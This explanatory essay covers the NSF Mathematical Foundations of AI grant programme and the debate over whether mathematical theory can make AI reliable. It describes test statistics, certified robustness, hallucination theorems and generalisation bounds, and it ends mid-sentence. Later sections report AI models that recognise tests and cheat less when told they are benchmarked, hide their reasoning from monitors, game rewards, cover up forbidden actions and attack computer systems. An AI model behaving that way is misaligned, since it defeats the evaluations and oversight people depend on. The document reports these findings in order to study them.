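# The NSF Mathematical Foundations of AI programme and the case for mathematical theory as a route to reliable AI

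## The NSF programme and what it funds

Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI) is a grant programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that supports basic research in most fields of science and engineering. The programme, announced in May 2024, funds teams of mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists who try to explain why modern AI systems work and when they fail, with proofs where possible. NSF holds that trustworthy AI depends on such theory, and that more computing power and experiments are unlikely to be enough without it.

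### Networks, training, tests and guarantees

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a further list of weights b and replaces any negative result with zero, so that it computes max(0, Wx + b). Other simple nonlinear functions can replace this last step. The next layer takes the result as its input. A picture goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and text as numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The output might be the probability that the picture shows a cat or, in a large language model (LLM), a probability for each possible next piece of text.

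Nobody picks the weights by hand. Developers start with random ones, run the network on examples and measure with a single number, the loss, how far its outputs are from the right ones. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest (the opposite of the gradient), and the training program takes a small step that way:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss),

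where η sets the length of the step. The program repeats this a great many times on fresh batches of examples. At the end the network does well on its training data by a method that no person wrote down and that people can rarely read off from the weights. What developers actually want is generalisation, which means good performance on data that the network did not train on.

Developers ordinarily check a network's reliability by testing it. Suppose a developer runs a network on 1,000 new inputs and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. For many purposes that is enough, but the test would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. The calculation also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. If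 they don't, a problem researchers call distribution shift, a clean test may be of very little use.

A guarantee is a proved statement that a system behaves in a stated way whenever stated assumptions hold. For example, a toy network with one input and two weights computes max(0, 2x − 1). For every x between 0 and 1, its output also lies between 0 and 1. The proof takes one line and covers infinitely many inputs, which no test could do. It does not cover inputs outside that range, such as x = 3, where the output is 5. For a network with billions of weights, a proof is far harder to find. The specification, a precise statement of how the system should behave, is often harder to write too, because "the answer is helpful and honest" is harder to state precisely than "the output lies between 0 and 1".

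### What NSF asks for

NSF sets out the programme's rules in *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a formal call for proposals (solicitation NSF 24-569). Four of the agency's directorates, its large scientific departments, jointly sponsor the programme: Mathematical and Physical Sciences; Computer and Information Science and Engineering; Engineering; and Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences.

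There are four research goals:

- a mathematical understanding of what determines the capabilities and limitations of current and emerging AI systems;
- principles, grounded in mathematics, for designing and analysing such systems;
- rigorous ways to characterise and validate learning algorithms and their predictions, together with research towards "provably reliable" general-purpose AI;
- new collaborations across disciplines and institutions.

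Only the third of these goals explicitly includes reliability, and in its most ambitious form. NSF's slides for applicants, also titled *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), add uncertainty quantification to that goal, so a project on how far to trust a model's own confidence would fit there too.

The sample questions in the solicitation are mostly about explaining why models behave as they do. One is about double descent, in which a model's error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows, contrary to the older statistical intuition that it should keep rising. Another is why networks keep working after engineers delete many of their weights. A third is about in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A good answer to any of these could matter for reliability,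 but NSF does not require applicants to show that it would. A project must tackle at least one key technical obstacle, with a reason to think the approach will work and an alternative in case it doesn't.

NSF judges every proposal on two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, which covers benefit to society. For MFAI, it adds two more: whether the team has complementary expertise and a compelling plan for collaboration, and how clearly the proposal sets out its mathematical and theoretical innovations. Reviewers therefore credit new mathematics under an explicit criterion, but credit gains in the safety of real systems only under the general criterion of broader impacts. That seems a natural choice for a science agency, though it means a proposal with strong mathematics can do well even if its applications are distant.

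Universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations in the United States may apply. Project leaders and other senior staff must have either a tenured or tenure-track post or a full-time paid research or teaching appointment at a US campus of an eligible organisation. Leaders and co-leaders may take part in only one proposal per deadline, but other senior staff may join more than one. People whose main job is at a for-profit company cannot serve as leaders or senior staff. This excludes employees of the companies that build the most capable models, who have the fullest access to those models.

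### The money

NSF expected to spend up to $8.5 million a year on new awards, with up to 15 awards in each yearly competition, each worth $500,000 to $1.5 million over 36 months. That budget would cover only five awards of the maximum size, and 15 awards would average at most about $567,000, close to the minimum. The NSF slides gave a range of roughly 8 to 15 awards a year, which is probably the better guide. If NSF spent the full amount in all three competitions, the programme would total $25.5 million.

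MFAI is a small part of NSF's work in AI. On its web page *Super Intelligence*, NSF puts its investments in the field at over $700 million a year. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications.) MFAI's yearly budget is at most about 1.2% of that sum, and a single grant can exceed it. NSF gave $9 million to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform on which academic researchers can run large language models and inspect their internal computations. That project also aims to explain how the models work, but by giving researchers a tool for experiments.

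MFAI continues a line of older programmes, so the $8.5 million is not all that NSF has spent on theory. The solicitation lists Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL), its successor SCALE MoDL, the data-science programme TRIPODS, a wider initiative called Harnessing the Data Revolution, and the Foundations of Machine Learning theme within NSF's national AI institutes. The concern with guarantees also predates MFAI. In the abstract of one award from MoDL, which NSF ran with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics, the researchers complained that people mostly use deep networks as black boxes "without formal guarantees on their performance", and that the networks' confidence scores are frequently wrong. The institutes are funded on a larger scale. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI researchers help lead national institutes on AI*, the Institute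 for Foundations of Machine Learning received $20 million in continued funding, more than two years' worth of MFAI awards.

### What the awards are for

Three projects that carry the MFAI label give an idea of what the money buys.

On 28 January 2026, UCLA announced a $1 million grant, shared with Purdue University, to study memorisation (UCLA, 2026). A model memorises when it stores and reproduces pieces of its training data instead of learning the general patterns its developers wanted. If the data included private records, the model may reveal them. Memorisation may also be associated with poor performance on new inputs. According to UCLA, the mathematician Hayden Schaeffer and the engineers Abolfazl Hashemi and Kaushik Roy plan to define memorisation quantitatively, then build computationally efficient indicators that detect when and how it happens during training. If they succeed, developers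 could spot the problem in time to change the training run. Such an indicator would measure memorisation without guaranteeing against it. Its value will depend on how well the measured quantity tracks the leaks people worry about, which can't be settled by mathematics alone.

David Chiang's project at the University of Notre Dame aims directly at guarantees. It has $760,000 in funding from August 2025 to July 2028, according to the NSF award record, *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*. The project studies expressivity, meaning what a given kind of model can and cannot compute. Chiang wants to separate the tasks that language models can solve at every scale from those they can solve at small scales but are certain to fail at larger ones. For example, a model that checks whether the brackets in an expression match might be right on every expression of up to a hundred symbols and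 yet be bound to go wrong on long enough ones, whatever its weights. A proof could establish this, but no test could, because every test stops at some length.

Chiang hopes to match the parts of a neural network with the parts of a formal logic, so that known facts about the logic also hold for the network. A similar correspondence, the Curry–Howard isomorphism, already matches proofs in a logic with programs in a programming language, and has let researchers in each field use the other's results. A proof that no weights can solve a task is a strong reason not to use that kind of model for it. Even if a proof shows that suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

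Zaid Harchaoui and Jelena Diakonikolas lead the third project, which the University of Washington and the University of Wisconsin–Madison share. NSF lists $600,000 for Washington in *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* and, in a companion record, $200,000 for Wisconsin from September 2025 to August 2028. The team is studying how the best generative models, which produce text, images or other content, perform so well "despite fundamental theoretical barriers", meaning mathematical reasons to expect worse. It draws on probability, statistics, information theory and variational analysis (roughly, the mathematics of finding the best solution among many).

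Two of the three projects can fairly be said to address reliability directly. The work on memorisation does so because leaked data and failure on new inputs are faults that users would notice, and the work on logic does so because its goal is guarantees. The Washington and Wisconsin project is about understanding first, and any gain in reliability would come later. The three together cost $2.56 million, less than a third of what NSF expected to spend on one competition, so they are too small a share to show the programme's overall balance.

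NSF also funds related work that may not be part of MFAI. It is paying up to $475,000, until September 2028, for a study of how AI models represent data and why their representations lead to mistakes such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". The researchers will look for general principles in cases simple enough to analyse, such as two-layer networks and modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), and then try to design alternatives to today's networks. The abstract doesn't mention MFAI, and the sum is just under the programme's minimum. The low sum is weak evidence, though, because partner universities can split a project between them, as Wisconsin's share shows. It is also unclear whether MFAI funds the grant to the University of California, Santa Barbara, that Walker (2026) reported on 25 October in *UCSB Team Wins Major Grant to Investigate Mathematical Foundations of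 AI*. The headline closely resembles the programme's name, but that is not enough to count the grant as an MFAI award.

### Where the programme stands

NSF scheduled three deadlines, in October 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Notre Dame and Wisconsin grants began in August and September 2025, before the second deadline, so they must come from the first competition. The last deadline was 9 October 2026. On Grants.gov, the federal catalogue of funding opportunities, the entry *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* (2024) closed that day and moved to the archive on 8 November. It was last updated on 2 October, before the deadline, which suggests that the archiving was routine and not a cancellation.

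The solicitation has no further application deadlines. NSF tries to decide on proposals within six months, so applicants in the final round should hear by about April 2027, though large or complex proposals can take longer. The number of awards will depend on the available funds and the quality of the proposals. Each project lasts 36 months, so research from the final round would continue into 2030.

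## The case that reliable AI needs mathematical theory

In its call for proposals, NSF gives three reasons for funding theory. It says that gaps in the foundations of AI "will soon limit advances in machine learning", and that more computing power and experiments alone are unlikely to close them. It also says that the risks of AI, including the ethical and social ones, "can only be addressed" by advances in its mathematical and theoretical foundations.

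Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. The claim about progress is a forecast from May 2024, and so far it looks wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, Levine (2026) cites a measure called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that an AI system still completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours in May 2026. The lack of theory doesn't seem to have held back this progress, though NSF set no date for "soon".

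Whether experiments are enough depends on the question. A company can find out whether a bigger model writes better code by building one and testing it, but no finite number of experiments can show that a certain failure will never happen. NSF's second claim is therefore much more plausible for reliability than for progress in general.

The claim about risks is too strong as worded, because "only" rules out managing them through laws or by deciding not to use a system. Levine wants more mathematics but calls the prevention of AI harms a mathematical problem only "in part", and leaves the questions of what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some important risks are hard to manage without theory.

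### What mathematicians hope to add

Levine hopes for AI that is legible, steerable and cooperative. A system is legible to the extent that people can understand how it represents concepts internally. Safety work now relies heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it reasons. Investigators used such transcripts after AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so this evidence may not remain available. A system is steerable if developers and users can change its behaviour in predictable ways while it runs. The current technique, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal values, is often brittle. Cooperativeness is a property of a whole society of people and AI systems, and means that their interactions turn out well for humanity.

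Levine thinks that mathematicians can probably define and measure all three properties, with great effort, and that engineers could then train and test systems for them. On this view, theory comes before testing and defines what engineers test for.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect that some regulation of AI will be necessary, and point out that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A building code can set a maximum load for a floor because engineers know how load leads to collapse. Large models have no agreed equivalent, but a theory that identified the relevant quantities could supply one. This argument is good but not decisive, because regulators approve drugs on the results of trials, sometimes without knowing how the drugs work.

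In a talk, *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability* (2026), Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician at LMU Munich, argued that the explanations researchers already produce for a model's answers can look convincing and still carry no meaningful information about the model. Someone has to state which properties a good explanation must have, and then find out whether a computer can calculate or verify them. Kutyniok presented rigorous guarantees for one approach, but there are also fundamental limits on what computers can do for interpretability more broadly.

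Anders Hansen and other mathematicians have found a limit of this sort in training. They call a network stable if a small change to its input does not change its answer. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), they proved that for many simple classification problems, any training procedure with a fixed architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers) yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. Yet networks that are both accurate and stable provably exist for the same problems. This supports NSF's doubts about computing power, since more computing power would not help a developer who kept the same architecture. The theorem leaves open what a developer could do by changing the architecture.

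### What tests leave open

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. Passing 10,000 tests without a failure lowers that limit to about 0.03%. If people use the system a million times a day, an error rate just under this lower limit still means about 300 failures a day. Those failures would hardly matter if the system labels holiday photos, but would be serious if it sets doses of medicine. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and would have to know the right answer to each.

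Under distribution shift, even the figure of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds, and there is no other figure to replace it. Levine's example is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. Testing it on more levels of the same kind could not reveal the mistake, because "move right" and "go to the coin" give the same result on all of them. The agent would pass any number of these tests but fail once the coin was moved.

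A tester who thought of moving the coin would catch this at once, so the example is partly an argument for more imaginative tests. But it is hard to know which of the countless possible differences to try. A theory that predicted which rule a network will learn would help, but mathematicians are a long way from having one. Levine lists a one-dimensional version of the coin game as an open problem. It has been solved for linear policies, but not for ordinary two-layer networks, even those with only two hidden units.

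### Certificates for images

Average failure rates are also of little use against an attacker, who looks for the inputs that fail. Such inputs are easy to find in image recognition, where an attacker can usually make a network give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers proposed many defences that withstood the attacks they tried, but other researchers then broke many of them with stronger attacks.

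Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a way out of this contest, by improving a technique that others had introduced. Take any image classifier and a picture x. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Run the classifier on all the copies and return the most common answer. This whole procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the original classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of noisy copies, and p is more than one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered picture x + δ with

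‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The right-hand side is the certified radius.

The proof bounds how many votes the winning answer can lose when the picture moves by δ and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues found the worst classifier consistent with p. It divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its share of votes for the winning answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius, so the winning answer also keeps its majority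 under every other classifier consistent with p. The proof assumes nothing else about the original classifier, so it works for networks of any size, whereas exact methods of checking a network had not scaled beyond about 100,000 internal values.

The standard measure is certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. Certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has risen a good deal since 2019. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, placed an existing noise-removing model in front of an existing classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also adjusted the classifier to work with the noise remover. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues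 (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the noise remover's most damaging mistakes.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning* (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
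| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Their lead over the 2024 method could therefore be due to chance, but the improvement since 2019 is too large for chance to explain.

The certificates cover every alteration within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the radius is small. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an alteration of size 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. An attacker could instead concentrate the change, and a radius of 1.0 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A photograph of the same cat from another angle differs from the first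 by far more than this, so the certificate does not cover it.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because a classifier can be stable and wrong. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1. Developers also have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability (99.9% in the 2025 experiments). The sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each took over 1,500 hours of GPU time. A newer method, in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), is nearly ten times as fast.

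### Why language models make things up

Theory can also show why a system fails. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text, produces what is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model should be expected to hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors.

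The proof links writing true statements to an easier task, recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the source of the training text and half of them random plausible errors. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In its simplest form, the theorem is

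error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that they have in the training source. Training tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. The middle term is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. So a well-calibrated base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones.

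For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds a birdwatcher has recorded are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which lower this bound to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples, and to about 8% with one million. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models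 Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Not all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never does. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system is not calibrated, so it is consistent with the theorem. Later stages of training can move a model closer to this kind of system.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations to the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". Some guesses will be right, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.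 If t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. For a model that is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. For one that is 95% sure, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

This advice is sensible but depends little on the theorem. It is trivial to prove, as the paper acknowledges, that guessing raises expected scores under ordinary grading. The harder problem is getting the people who run the main benchmarks to change them. Until they do, a developer who trained for honesty alone would do worse on them.

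Three other results concern when a system must abstain or err, but they are further from practice because, unlike the theorem about birthdays, none gives an error rate for a real model. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) shows that for certain families of problems, any algorithm that always returns a plausible answer will be wrong infinitely often. Under suitable conditions, another algorithm is never wrong but sometimes runs forever without answering. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system that makes no false claims, and that people assume makes none, cannot solve some problems that are easy for a human, under strict definitions of these terms. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study an idealised learner that must produce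 new sentences of an unknown language. They show that for some collections of languages, no learner can be guaranteed to eventually stop making errors, but one can be guaranteed to make them ever more rarely.

### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues have a different kind of theory in mind. They want something like physics, which predicts measurable features of how networks train, and they call it learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence that it is on its way:

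- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If a network's layers only multiply, without replacing negative results with zero, mathematicians can show under certain starting conditions that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, much as a gas is easier to describe than its molecules. In the limit of infinite width (the number of units in each layer), a network's internal features either stay almost fixed during training or adapt to the data, depending on how its designers scale the weights.
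- Simple laws fit some measurements. The loss of a large model falls along a predictable curve as developers add data, computing power or weights, although nobody can yet reliably calculate the steepness of the curve in advance.
- Researchers can separate the effects of the many settings that developers choose before training.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

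This is decent evidence that training has regularities that a theory could explain. It is weaker evidence that theory can provide guarantees, because Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to proved worst-case limits. They hope to help safety indirectly, by giving firmer foundations to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a trained network do.

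The work on settings has already produced a tool that developers use. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, the length η of each training step. Training is slow if η is too small and unstable if it is too large. Under the usual set-up, the best value falls as networks get wider, roughly because each unit adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before. When every weight moves a little in a helpful direction, the total effect therefore grows with the width. A developer who found the best η on a small network would have to search again at full size, where each trial is very expensive.

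Theorists wrote the learning rate as η = η₀ × width^c and studied which values of c, along with similar exponents for the starting weights, keep training stable as the width grows without limit. Leaving aside choices that make training unstable or ineffective, they found that a network's internal features either stay frozen or keep developing. The scaling that lets them develop is the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. With μP, the best η₀ stays nearly the same as the width changes. In one experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the best value drifted downwards with width under the usual set-up but hardly moved under μP. Developers can therefore find a good η₀ on small, cheap models and use it for a large one.

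The theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes networks of unlimited width and real ones are far narrower. Later research suggests that the few quantities that matter stabilise quickly as networks grow. μP saves money and computing time, which supports NSF's hope that theory will help progress, but it does not make a model safer. A developer who uses it gets much the same model for less money, or a larger one for the same money, and either model may still make up facts such as people's birthdays.

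## The case that theory lags practice and misses frontier risks

Engineers built today's AI systems largely by trial and error. Advocates of theory accept this. Simon and colleagues write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". A critic of programmes like MFAI can go further and argue that theorists haven't explained why neural networks work, that the most worrying risks are too vague to prove anything about, and that theory cannot keep up with the companies that build the models.

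### Theory has explained little of what works

Older statistics had a simple account of generalisation. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so if it passes close to a hundred data points, the fit is unlikely to be luck. A model with more adjustable numbers than data points can fit almost anything, so a good fit is little evidence that it will work on new data. On this account, a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 pictures should memorise them and fail on new ones.

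In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". Ordinary image networks trained on these pictures learned the random labels perfectly, but classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels, a network with about 1.6 million weights also fitted its training pictures perfectly, but it classified between 86% and 89% of new ones correctly, depending on the settings.

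This result undermined attempts to explain generalisation by counting weights. A generalisation bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples is the same whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the gap between training error and error on new pictures is 90 percentage points, so a correct bound must be at least that large. It therefore can't explain why the gap is only 11 to 14 points with true labels.

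A short calculation shows how weak such bounds are for a large model. Suppose that a model takes C bits to write down, and that there are n independent training examples. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its error on the examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). There are 2^C models of that length and training might pick any of them, so the chance that at least one is this misleading is at most 2^C × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

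gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A language model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has C = 112 billion. With ten million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 62. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require describing the whole model in about 290,000 bits, less than many photos take up on a phone.

Theorists tried to replace the number of weights with subtler measures, such as the size of the weights after training. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that attempts based on uniform convergence may be hopeless. Uniform convergence is the strategy used in the calculation above, which shows that training error is close to true error for every model that training might pick. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell apart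 points on two spheres, one just inside the other, in a space of many dimensions. It did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the matching place on the other sphere, and the network got nearly all of the moved points wrong, although they were as typical a sample as the originals. So a network with a tiny true error can have a measured error of almost 100% on a typical sample, and a bound that covers all such pairs of networks and samples must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the two errors. This remains true even if the bound covers only the networks that training actually produces.

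The best reply is that C can be the size of the network after compression, which depends on what the network has learned, rather than its raw size. In Zhang's experiment, the 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them can't have a much shorter description. The formula then gives a bound of about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. True labels follow patterns, which take less space to store. If a network trained on them fitted into 10,000 bits, the bound would be 0.26.

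Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They let training change the weights only along a limited number of directions, and stored the changes at low precision. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, they guaranteed that the model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is wrong at most about 96% of the time. Random guessing among some 50,000 tokens would be wrong 99.998% of the time, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is too weak to justify relying on the model in a product.

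A successor, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts every token as an example instead of every document, and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion weights. This helps because there are far more tokens than documents. With two bits per weight and a trillion tokens, the formula would give a bound of about 0.22 if the tokens were independent. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the proof uses a more general inequality. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, adds a reason the bounds should improve as models grow. When developers increase weights and data in proportion, the number of weights per token stays the same, while the loss varies less from token to token and compression reduces the model's accuracy less.

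So theorists have a partial answer to the puzzle of 2017. These generalisation bounds are valuable as explanations, but as guarantees they leave out most of what a user would want to know. They apply to the compressed copy of the model. The bounds that count tokens cover predictions of the next word after passages like those in the training text, and do not directly cover new documents. All of the bounds assume that the source of the text stays the same, and none covers the later stages of training or whether what the model writes is true. An ordinary test also gives a much tighter figure. If a developer fixes the model before testing it on 10,000 fresh examples, C drops out of the formula and the margin is about 0.012.

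They are also incomplete as explanations. Simon and colleagues think learning is probably a kind of compression, but say nobody yet knows how a network's design and training produce it. Some critics conclude that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues want both, and argue convincingly that no single way of learning can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so any explanation must refer to the structure of real data. Zhang's random labels are an example of such arbitrary data.

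Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that competent people have looked for a theory for decades and failed. They reply that the successes of deep learning are recent and have given theorists many new regularities to explain. They add that the field has grown and that major sciences have usually needed several decades. They also address the complaint that language models are far too complex, conceding that a first-principles account of one will take considerable time. Meanwhile they hope for "local theories" of small parts of the system, such as μP and a family of methods for tracing a model's outputs back to particular training examples. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it concedes a lot, because a local theory of learning rates can be excellent and still not show whether the finished model is reliable.

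### Nobody has defined the worst risks

An image classifier can be given a certificate because the specification is simple: the answer must not change when the picture changes by less than a given amount. There is no agreed specification for deception, for gaming a reward (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) or for behaving differently when tested. Without one, the critic says, theorists have no precise statement to prove about the risks that matter most.

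These risks have already appeared in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. It cites recent incidents, including one during its own testing, in which agents did not. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

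One difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measures this by having a judge model score transcripts of its audits from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, against 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema also complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A judge's score is useful for comparing models, but one can't prove a theorem about it.

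A small experiment gives an idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

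The companies' own researchers have moved towards quicker methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the need for usable methods has grown. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

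This is evidence about priorities more than about what is possible. Full explanation may also be closer than it seemed. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the company Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of the activity of a model's internal units raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and that most units have a single identifiable role. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' models.

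Defenders of theory answer that finding the right definitions is itself mathematical work. Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining the behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. Failures in use can reveal a fault in any of the earlier stages. A tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians might return a flawless proof of a weaker statement than the user had in mind, in which case the fault lies in the definition. A company may want its recommendation system to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure time spent on the platform. Content that makes people angry or anxious can then score well. Much gaming of rewards has this form, and more testing against the same measure would not expose it.

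Behaving differently under test looks like an easier case. One could require that

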